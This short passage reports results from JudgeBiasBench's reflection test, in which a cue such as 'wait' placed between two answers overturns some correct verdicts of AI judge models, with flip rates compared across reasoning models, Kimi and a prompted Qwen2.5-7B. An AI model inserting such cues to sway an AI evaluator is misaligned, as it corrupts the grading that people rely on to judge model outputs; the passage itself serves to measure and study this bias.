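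The three reasoning models in JudgeBiasBench's reflection test were not unusually easy to mislead with a remark such as "wait" between two answers. A model that has learned to write "wait" before correcting itself could treat the remark as a sign that the second answer corrects the first. Such remarks overturned between 8.5% and 11.9% of the reasoning models' correct verdicts, compared with 8.7% for Kimi and 33.7% for the prompted Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues give no separate reflection score for the judges they trained with GRPO, so it is still unknown whether learning to reason as a judge makes this bias stronger or weaker.
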